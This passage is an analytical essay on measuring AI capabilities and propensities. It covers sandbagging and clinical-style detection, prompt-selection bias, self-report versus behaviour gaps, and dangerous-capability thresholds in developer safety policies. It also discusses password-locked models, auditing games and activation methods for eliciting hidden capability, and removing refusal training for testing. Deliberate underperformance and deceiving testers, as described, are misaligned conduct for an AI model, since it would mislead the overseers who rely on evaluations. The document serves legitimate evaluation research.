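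Many developers also offer a setting that controls reasoning effort more directly. GPT-6 Astra did much better at maximum effort than at low effort on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, but about equally well at every level on the adapted one. So even a large change in effort may make little difference when the other background conditions suit the model.

### Underperforming on purpose

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging violates Sackett's condition that the test-taker accept the instruction to do their best. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. Unlike a refusal, which an evaluator can see, sandbagging may look exactly like inability.

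Clinical psychologists have long used questions with two possible answers to catch patients who fake poor memory. Someone who knows nothing should get about half right. On 100 questions, a person who guesses will get 35 or fewer right less than 0.2% of the time, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models told to do badly. The models chose certain positions in the list of options more often, rather than avoiding the right answers. In a companion study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, this pattern gives a score close to chance, which the clinical method can't distinguish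 from ignorance. The uneven choices are a clue, but a model that doesn't know the answers may also choose some letters more often, so a tester would need to know its usual pattern.

These models did badly because they were instructed to. "Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability" (2026) notes that models have also underperformed without such an instruction in controlled settings, but none of these experiments shows how often this happens in ordinary evaluations. The possibility still makes low scores harder to trust than high ones, because a model can fail deliberately but can't reliably succeed at a task beyond its ability.

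### Why a short test may not suit a model

Sackett's third condition was a short period, because people can't keep up full effort for long. Models don't get tired, and ordinary use doesn't change their weights. But on long tasks, small errors can add up, and the record of the work may outgrow what the software lets the model see, as happened to GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

But extra time also lets a model reason, check its work and try again. A test of a model's maximum performance may therefore be long and expensive, unlike the short test used for a cashier. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that benchmarks can understate what models do in real use because they tend to have small budgets and short tasks. They can also overstate it, because their tasks tend to be easy to specify and to grade automatically. The paper recommends adding long, messy, real-world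 tasks and studying a few of them closely.

Time also matters less in measuring a model's typical performance than a person's. A cashier has good and bad days, so researchers average her work over weeks. A model's results vary mainly with what users ask and how they ask it, so the natural counterpart to four weeks of a cashier's work is a large, representative sample of requests.

### The best of many prompts

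Evaluators often try several prompts because it is hard to know in advance which will work. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that politeness sometimes helped a model answer a question and sometimes hurt. If S(*p*) is a model's score with prompt *p*, and an evaluator tries *k* prompts, the two obvious summaries are

maximum = max(S(*p*₁), …, S(*p*ₖ))

average = (S(*p*₁) + … + S(*p*ₖ)) / *k*

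The maximum tends to be too high, because the winning prompt is partly the luckiest one. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% with each of 20 prompts, and the evaluator asks 100 questions with each. Chance gives every score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about

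50% + 1.87 × 5% ≈ 59%

although no prompt is better than any other. With 1,000 questions, the figure would be about 53%. The bias is also smaller if the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the best of the 20 scores about 57%.

The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another. In the example, the expected score on the new questions is 50%, because the prompt's good luck on the first set doesn't carry over. The same bias can affect other searches. Heidari and colleagues reported results from the best of many layers in each model, but also used random directions to check that the signal was real.

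Testing the chosen prompt on separate questions removes the luck from its score, but a better prompt may still exist. Even an unbiased score may therefore be well below what the model can do. The average across prompts estimates typical performance only if the prompts resemble those that people use, in roughly the same proportions.

### One attempt and a hundred

If a model succeeds on 2% of independent attempts, the probability of at least one success in 100 is

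1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The 2% chance of success on a single attempt matters for harms where the first attempt decides the outcome, for example because a failure alerts the victim or uses up scarce materials. When someone can easily try again and recognise a success, as an attacker often can when looking for a flaw in software, the relevant figure is the 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. An attacker who can't tell which of the 100 answers are good has to pick one at random, and so still has only a 2% chance of success.

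The calculation also assumes that the model has the same 2% chance of success on every task. An average of 2% could also mean that it always succeeds on one task in 50 and never on the others, in which case repeated attempts at a task would not help. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found that models often repeat their answers. They asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, 20 times per dilemma. Even where people were evenly divided, on average over 91% of a model's answers favoured the same course of action. Models may be less predictable on other tasks, but an evaluator should report the success rate for each task as well as the average.

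For harmful propensities, the number of conversations matters more than the number of attempts. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 500 conversations would have only a 5% chance of catching it, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

### Measuring a propensity

Because a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives each question an ideal band, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. A model with propensity θ succeeds with probability

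P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and *A* makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle.

In one of the paper's examples, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is best because it is worth $15 on average, compared with $10 for the first and $5 for the third. A reckless model might choose the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one the certain $10. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the paper's formulas and a basic steepness of 1, *a* is about 1.65 and *A* is about 1.08. A model at −1 then always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds about 4% of the time.

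The researchers measured four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a habit of answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. They wrote about 250 questions for each, easy enough that a lack of capability would rarely cause a mistake, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the bands. They then found the value of θ that best fit each model's right and wrong answers. They also used instructions of graded strength to push the models in either direction. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the direction and strength of the instructions.

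These results show that the method can detect a change that someone has deliberately made. That is quite different from measuring typical performance, which is how people behave when nobody has told them how to. The models also differed widely when tested without such instructions. For example, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, while Nemotron scored close to zero. But even these runs used multiple-choice questions that a model might recognise as a test.

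To test whether propensities help to predict success, the researchers trained a program to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text, so a model that always answered would do badly. The program first used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities. Adding a rating for the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average quality of the predictions by just under 0.02, from between 0.67 and 0.69 to between 0.69 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

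On six benchmarks not designed to test propensities, ratings for three propensities improved predictions by 0.019 when the program had not trained on the benchmark. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Both gains are small, although predictions for unfamiliar tasks are more useful. The comparison is also indirect, because the program used ratings of the questions, not the models' measured propensities.

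### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure people's propensities with questionnaires, which take less effort than observing behaviour. Researchers have given models the same questionnaires, and the answers are often consistent enough to look like a personality. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers with their behaviour on tasks that measured, among other things, risk-taking and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score but hardly affected its sycophancy.

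The questionnaires may be partly to blame. Broad traits such as agreeableness predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for the specific task they would face. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and checked whether it acted differently when it gave different answers. The correlations depended heavily on whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation:

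| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted the first three behaviours about as well as people's intentions predict theirs, while broad traits predicted almost nothing. When they were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a clearly positive overall correlation. For sycophancy, the models' answers to the questionnaire stayed fairly stable, but their behaviour changed. The questionnaire seems to have acted as an instruction while it was part of the prompt. For stereotypes, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more bias.

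These questionnaires use categories made for people, but models' self-descriptions also matched their behaviour poorly on a questionnaire designed for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers formed five stable traits. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was only 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to reveal a much stronger correlation had there been one.

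Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, though that figure is uncertain with only 25 models. For caution, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch in advice. Models often said they favoured thinking before acting, but then recommended impulsive actions.

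Unlike a person filling in a questionnaire, who can remember how they have behaved, a model normally has no record of its other conversations. Contreras also suggests that developers' training gives models a consistent way of describing themselves without making their behaviour match. The most reliable way to learn how a model typically behaves is therefore to sample its behaviour and have people rate it. Using other language models as judges is cheaper but riskier. On a trait that is roughly being a good assistant, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

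## What dangerous-capability thresholds measure, 2023 to 2026

People's ratings of ordinary replies show how a model usually behaves. A developer worried about biological weapons needs to know how much help a determined user could get from the model, which is closer to maximum than to typical performance. AI companies address this in published safety policies that list capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic issued the first such policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

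The wording of dangerous-capability thresholds mixes four kinds of claim, though the thresholds read like statements about what a model can do. A clause may concern the score a model got, an ability it has, what a realistic attacker could draw out of it, or its uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the tools already available.

### Four kinds of clause

All four appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026:

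| Kind of clause | Anthropic's wording | What an evaluator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "4x or more in Effective Compute" | How well the model did on a set of tests |
| Ability | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Whether the model could do the job |
| Attacker | "researchers cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model" | What people with an attacker's resources could get it to do |
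| Uplift | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | How much better those people do with the model than without it |

Effective Compute expresses test results as computing power. A 4x increase means that a model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as an older model would have if its developer had trained it with four times the computation. Anthropic used the figure to decide when a model needed a thorough assessment, not as a danger level in itself.

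The clause about an entry-level researcher doesn't specify a test. To apply it, Anthropic chose an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that could not do those tasks could hardly replace a researcher. The checkpoint could only help show that a model fell short of the clause, since a model might pass it and still be far from doing a researcher's whole job.

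Whether a model meets an attacker clause depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic assumed a moderately resourced group without confidential information or large amounts of custom-built infrastructure. A model could therefore be below the threshold for such a group and above it for a government.

Uplift depends on what the person could have used instead. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with no AI, 25% with a rival company's public model and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over no AI but 5 over the rival model. If the comparison is always with the latest alternatives, a model's uplift shrinks as its competitors improve, even though the model itself has not changed.

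### How one policy moves between them

Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic technical training measures uplift, although it begins with the words "The ability to". Whether a model significantly helps someone depends partly on what that person already knows.

Anthropic's procedure for applying the 2025 thresholds shifted further, calling for a thorough assessment when a model's score had risen enough or when six months' worth of new elicitation methods had accumulated. The second trigger could apply to an old model whose weights had not changed. That trigger makes sense only if a model may have competence that better prompts and scaffolds will later bring out.

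In the assessment, Anthropic had to produce strong evidence that the model "does not have the requisite skills", which is a claim about competence, and check that poor results were not due to the design of the tests. It also had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results. Anthropic could meet the second requirement without meeting the first if the model had the skills but they were too hard for an attacker to elicit.

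If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had a dangerous ability, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The policy acknowledged that this might happen well before a model was demonstrably close to a threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, announcing stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes the same shift within a single sentence. It states that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", explains these as meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background, and places the model below the next threshold because it can't replace rare experts. The first phrase describes a property of the model, the second an effect on a person, and the third a comparison with the labour market.

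Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted users. A novice who asked for help with a weapon would presumably get less from Fable than from Mythos. The verdict on the model's capabilities therefore concerns what it could do for a person without those extra safeguards.

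### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Other developers' policies contain a similar mixture. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines its "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats by uplift to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from shifting as new models appear, but each year it becomes harder to find out how people would do with only those older tools. The "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks is mostly about what a model can do, such as find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

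Under OpenAI's elicitation rule, evaluations should approximate everything that the adversary in a given scenario could extract from the model, using the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI then uses the scores to judge an attacker's chances of success and, from those, how much uplift the model would give a novice.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The weapons level concerns uplift to people with low to medium resources and the additional harm likely to result. For AI research, one level concerns a model that can automate the work of a research team at comparable cost, and another concerns a model that has been used to accelerate AI development well beyond historical rates. Only the automation level describes an ability in the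 ordinary sense. A model could be able to accelerate research that much and still fall below the acceleration level because nobody had yet used it to do so.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it set their own danger thresholds, which can differ from company to company. They must define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add other measures such as propensities or estimates of harm. The code is more specific about elicitation. All signatories must use methods that match what people misusing the model could realistically do, and must reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging.

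### Testing without refusal training

Anthropic promised in 2025 to test versions of its models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The company assumed that attackers might find jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) or steal the weights. Someone with the weights could probably remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Testing the version that refuses would then measure refusals that a serious attacker can get past.

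At a minimum, Anthropic would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as seldom as possible. It would also consider what scaffolds and expert prompting could add. Removing refusals alone could still give a low score, because a model without refusal training may answer every request but be bad at following a long set of instructions.

Testing a version of a model that has not had refusal training treats refusal as a limit on performance. It assumes that the underlying competence survives refusal training, as Harding and Sharadin argued it mostly does. But the tested and released versions have different weights. The test would overstate the released model's competence if refusal training had erased some knowledge, and understate it if the released model had learned useful skills at a later stage of training that the tested version skipped.

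Fine-tuning for a test may also teach an ability instead of bringing out an existing one, as it may have done with BERT. The difference hardly matters for an attacker clause, because if a moderately resourced group could do the same fine-tuning, the danger is the same whether the model already knew the material or learned it from the group's examples. An evaluator needs more evidence to show that the original model had the ability than to show what an attacker could obtain.

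People who can use a model only through its maker's website can't alter its weights, so Anthropic provided a separate test for this case, in which its own testers attack the complete system with all its safeguards on. A model that fails the capability test because it is dangerous without its safeguards can still pass this one. This combination allows a company to release a model above a threshold.

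Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in November 2026, has no comparable rule about removing refusal training. It requires the company to report its evaluations and other evidence but does not specify the methods. However, one of its thresholds, like Harding and Sharadin's definition, depends on what would happen if the model tried. It covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage "if directed toward this goal".

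### How ambiguous the thresholds proved

Anthropic's first policy was the most precise about testing, with figures such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer in scale. In October 2024, the company replaced these with a general duty to match the efforts of potential adversaries, because specific methods went out of date and the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which might miss new risks or turn out stricter than the threshold itself.

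An account of the policy's first year, still on its web page (Anthropic, 2026), shows that the precise rules did not guarantee good elicitation. Some evaluations left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (taking the best of several answers). Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. It may have been right, but the omitted techniques are among the easiest for an outsider to try.

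By early 2026, the ability clauses were also becoming harder to apply. On February 10, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying only on that verdict.

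Two weeks later, Anthropic issued its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. The company admitted that it could not specify in detail beforehand which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. Instead of setting fixed lists of safeguards for future models, it asked developers for a strong argument that the risks were low. Anthropic acknowledged a drawback: developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

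The new threshold for AI research soon proved ambiguous as well. It applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress and described the change as minor.

The two readings differ greatly. The policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for an overall ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the original rate (3 × 3 × 3).

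Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. Under that assumption, multiplying labour by *L* speeds up algorithmic progress by √*L*. With the figures in Anthropic's example, the overall pace of AI progress changes by a factor of

(1 + √*L*) / 2

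Doubling researchers' productivity (*L* = 2) would speed up AI progress by only about 21%, and doubling the pace of progress would take a ninefold increase in productivity. Cotra, who works at the non-profit evaluator METR, estimates that doubling the pace initially required a roughly four- to ninefold increase. She thinks the requirement may since have risen to about tenfold, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. By any of these rough estimates, a threshold read as doubling productivity would be much easier to reach than one read as doubling the pace of progress.

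Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In February, it concerned significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams. Since May, it has concerned a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop such weapons. Under the policy, a model does this if a well-resourced team could use it to achieve what would have required a world-leading specialist if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. The threshold therefore still concerns uplift, measured against 2023 models, although the new wording appears to describe an ability.

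### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold for automated AI research moved furthest from any one model. Anthropic revised it again in July 2026, noting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company can now meet it in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has several conditions:

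- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice the fastest extended rate it has observed without them.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to causes such as more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

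On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and said explicitly that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had reported that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

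As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. More thorough testing of Mythos 5.2 could not have produced the November 10 verdict, because even perfect elicitation would show only what that model can do. The verdict depends on models Anthropic has yet to build, its past rate of progress and the causes of any change.

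The same model weights could also fall on either side of this threshold in different circumstances. Suppose AI tools would double a company's rate of progress, but a chip shortage halves it, so progress continues at the old rate. Anthropic specified in July that it would not count such a case, since the trend might continue unchanged. Yet the tools would be contributing as much as they would at a company with plenty of chips, where the rate would double. And if the company stopped using its models for research, they would keep their abilities but no longer contribute to its progress.

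Estimates of the past rate were already close to the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated from the private version that the company's figures implied 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold in a year and a factor of 2 would mean 81-fold, and no index of AI capabilities is likely to be precise enough to distinguish them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

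Cotra went further on November 6, four days before the announcement. She had not seen the confidential evidence, but judged from METR's public assessment that progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI, and that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her argument relies on an observed rate of progress, while Anthropic's relies on an expected one, so they could reach the same conclusion even if they disagreed about the evidence.

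There is a good case for letting expectations count, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits may respond too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't identify those models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

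Part of the policy still applies the threshold to individual models. Under it, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model requires outside review. After November 10, Anthropic had met the threshold as a company but had publicly named no model that crossed it. Read literally, the review requirement then applied to nothing. Zinner reports that the company was still evaluating the implications.

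## Whether latent competence gives a threshold something fixed to refer to

Most capability thresholds, unlike the one Anthropic met in November 2026, concern a particular model that already exists. A developer who searches such a model for latent competence assumes that the model has a definite amount of it, which a bad test can miss but not change. If that is right, a capability threshold works like an airline's weight limit for suitcases, because a suitcase weighs the same however accurate the scale is.

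For latent competence to serve a threshold as weight serves a baggage limit, it must meet three requirements, which follow from the purpose of a threshold rather than from any company's policy. It must not change merely because testing improves. Competent testers working separately must get about the same result. And it must track harm. An airline could check the colour of suitcases as reliably as their weight, but colour, unlike weight, doesn't affect the risk of injury to baggage handlers.

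Testers can easily agree on a model's score on one specified test, but the score is a poor guide to harm if users later find a better setup. Latent competence may be a better guide because it includes what those users could get the model to do.

### Abilities that researchers know are there

The best argument that a threshold refers to something fixed is that a better prompt can raise a model's score without changing its weights, which suggests that the earlier test missed an ability the model already had. But the new prompt might also have supplied what was missing. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have built models with an ability they know is there, then tried to find it as an outsider would.

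Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used models that did a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise did about as badly as a much weaker model. The password showed the researchers what full performance looked like. They then tried to restore it by training the models without the password, on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice exams and explaining errors in code:

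| Training without the password | What came back |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, for tasks with long answers | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers, for multiple-choice questions | Most of it |
| Good demonstrations from only one subject | Usually about as much as with all subjects |
| Any number of demonstrations by a mediocre model | Often only part of it |
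| Rewards for correct answers, without demonstrations | Most of it for the two programming tasks, but less for mathematics when the model's visible answers were very poor |
| Demonstrations from a field where the model hid nothing | Not much |

One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so most of the recovered skill must have been in the weights already. On two of the four tasks, the score rose slightly even when the researchers trained a model on the weaker model's poor answers. Explaining errors in code was a partial exception, because demonstrations quickly improved it but never brought it up to the level the model reached with the password.

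The failures also matter for thresholds, because a tester with only mediocre demonstrations and no password would have underestimated the model's ability without any sign of the error. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The hidden ability stayed the same throughout their experiments, but testers could agree on its size only if they had good demonstrations, which are hardest to get for tasks that no available expert can do.

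In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up the search as a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability on some tests, and the other team had to identify them. At first, the testers could read the models' answers, vary the prompts and examine the activations, but not train the models. They identified one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the remaining three models. When they were allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

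A single correct demonstration from the test in question restored full performance in every model that was hiding an ability. Training a model not to refuse did not have this effect, nor did demonstrations from tests on which it was hiding nothing. The testers still did badly because the same treatment sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding an ability. This matters less for a threshold than it did in the contest, because a model whose score rises after one demonstration could probably do more than its first test showed, whether or not it was hiding anything.

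The clearest evidence that testers can bring out an ability without teaching it comes from changing a model's activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, moved one coordinate of the activations close to its value when the model answers honestly. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between performance when hiding an ability and performance when answering honestly, about as much as fine-tuning did. An adjustment derived from grade-school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding, which those questions could hardly have taught it.

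All these experiments show that latent competence can exist and that testers can miss it. They don't show that every model has a definite amount of it, because the researchers knew in advance what full performance was. Taylor and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. An ordinary model has no password, so someone has to choose which conditions count as revealing its full ability.

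### The problem of unrestricted conditions

Latent competence could be defined as success under any conditions at all. A threshold would then refer to something fixed, because what a given set of weights would do with each possible prompt doesn't depend on which prompts anyone has tried. But a model that could only copy would cross every threshold, because a prompt can contain the answer.

A mathematical result by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, shows how serious the problem is. They designed a Transformer with fixed weights that can compute anything a computer can compute, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple code, and the model carries out the instructions one at a time, writing down each step to keep track of its progress. A finite prompt could not list the answers instead, because there can be infinitely many inputs.

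Qiu and colleagues constructed this model for a proof that assumes exact arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that a commercial model could do the same. But a threshold can't refer simply to success under some conditions, because with unrestricted prompts their model would count as able to do anything a program can do, even though it contains no knowledge of chemistry, biology or software flaws.

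Harding and Sharadin require that the model's output be best explained as an attempt at the task, which excludes a prompt that tells the model to answer 57. Their test may not exclude a prompt that supplies a method. Suppose the prompt for Qiu's model contains a program for addition. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 34 changes the answer from 57 to 58, and rewriting the program in an equivalent form leaves the answer the same. The model therefore passes the behavioural test for trying to add, although its method of addition came entirely from the prompt. Harding and Sharadin wrote a few months before Qiu's result, so they could not have considered it.

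Greenblatt and colleagues have a stricter rule. They say a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to show it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself provide the capability. For translating single words from French, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. The rule would also exclude the program for addition. But they call their account informal, and many prompts fall between the request and the dictionary. A page of French grammar, a list of common mistakes or ten translated words would each supply some of what a translator has to know.

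Estimating how much information a prompt could contain helps in some of these cases. If the same 50-word instruction raises a model's score on 1,000 varied questions from 40% to 70%, it is too short to have contained the 300 extra answers, but it may have contained a method for finding them all. The extra memory in the counting example was an easy case because it held no information about the task. An expert who helps with a real task usually gives the model both working space and useful information.

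### Which limits to set aside

Chomsky could use a grammar to identify which limits lay outside a speaker's competence. Nobody has a comparable description of the knowledge involved in, say, helping someone make a weapon. Such a description would have to separate knowledge of the subject from skill at explaining it, noticing a user's mistakes and searching for missing facts, and specify which of these belong to the ability.

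Voudouris and colleagues regard this gap as the central scientific task for AI evaluation, not as a defect in their account. But until the gap is closed, two competent teams can choose different conditions and get different results without either making a mistake.

Linguists set aside lapses of attention and limited memory because they want to study grammar. Even with a good theory of what a model knows, an evaluator can't set aside persistence and planning in the same way, because a long cyberattack without human help, the subject of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, requires both.

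Suppose two models know equally much about software, and that an attack takes 200 steps, each of which must succeed. One model gets each step right 99% of the time and the other 99.9%. Their chances of finishing are

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% and 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If competence means what a model knows, ignoring occasional slips, the two models are equally competent, but one is about six times as likely to succeed. A threshold based on competence in this sense would be a poor guide to harm. A developer could count reliability over long tasks as part of competence, but then the threshold would refer to performance under stated conditions, such as 200 steps without help.

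Knowledge still matters, because users can supply some of the persistence a model lacks. A harness that checks each step and repeats the failed ones might bring the first model close to the second. It could do much less for a model that was persistent but lacked the knowledge of what to look for.

Harm also depends on the user. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a model can create malware from the claim that inexperienced programmers can create malware with it. The second could be true even if the first is false, and they leave the relation between the two to other work. Suppose a model gives correct answers that only people with some training can follow. Its competence is the same whoever uses it, but an expert learns nothing new, a complete novice can't use the answers, and a student in the field might get a lot of help.

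*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, calls uplift studies particularly relevant to the risk of malicious use. The result of an uplift study depends on both the model and the people in the study, so examining the model's weights could not reveal it.

### The comparison with solubility

Defenders of latent competence can reply that a property can be real even if it depends on conditions. At 25°C, about 36 grams of table salt dissolve in 100 grams of water, while hardly any dissolves in cooking oil. "Salt is soluble" is incomplete until someone names the liquid, but chemists still treat solubility as a real property. Voudouris and colleagues use solubility as an example of a disposition, a stable property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. They list temperature, time and surface area among the things solubility depends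 on, and they think an AI system's capabilities are dispositions too.

A regulator doesn't need to resolve philosophers' disagreements about the details of abilities and dispositions. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* points out that dispositions, like abilities, persist when nothing brings them out, but that not every disposition is an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as properties of agents, which might mean that language models have none. Middlebury's *Dispositions in the Philosophy of Science*, a set of teaching notes, mentions a more sceptical view, on which salt dissolves on particular occasions but has no further property called solubility. Someone who holds that view can still follow a rule about how much salt must dissolve in a litre of water at 25°C. A rule about what a model does under stated conditions also doesn't require the model to be an agent.

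So a threshold that names its conditions refers to something, but some wordings are much more stable than others. "With the best prompt our testers have found" changes every time the testers find a better one. "With whatever methods attackers now use" changes as attackers learn, even if nobody tests the model again. "With the best prompt that five specialists could find in a month" doesn't change with testing, provided the policy also fixes the specialists' training and tools. Even if nobody knows the exact result, the testers' estimates of it can be right or wrong.

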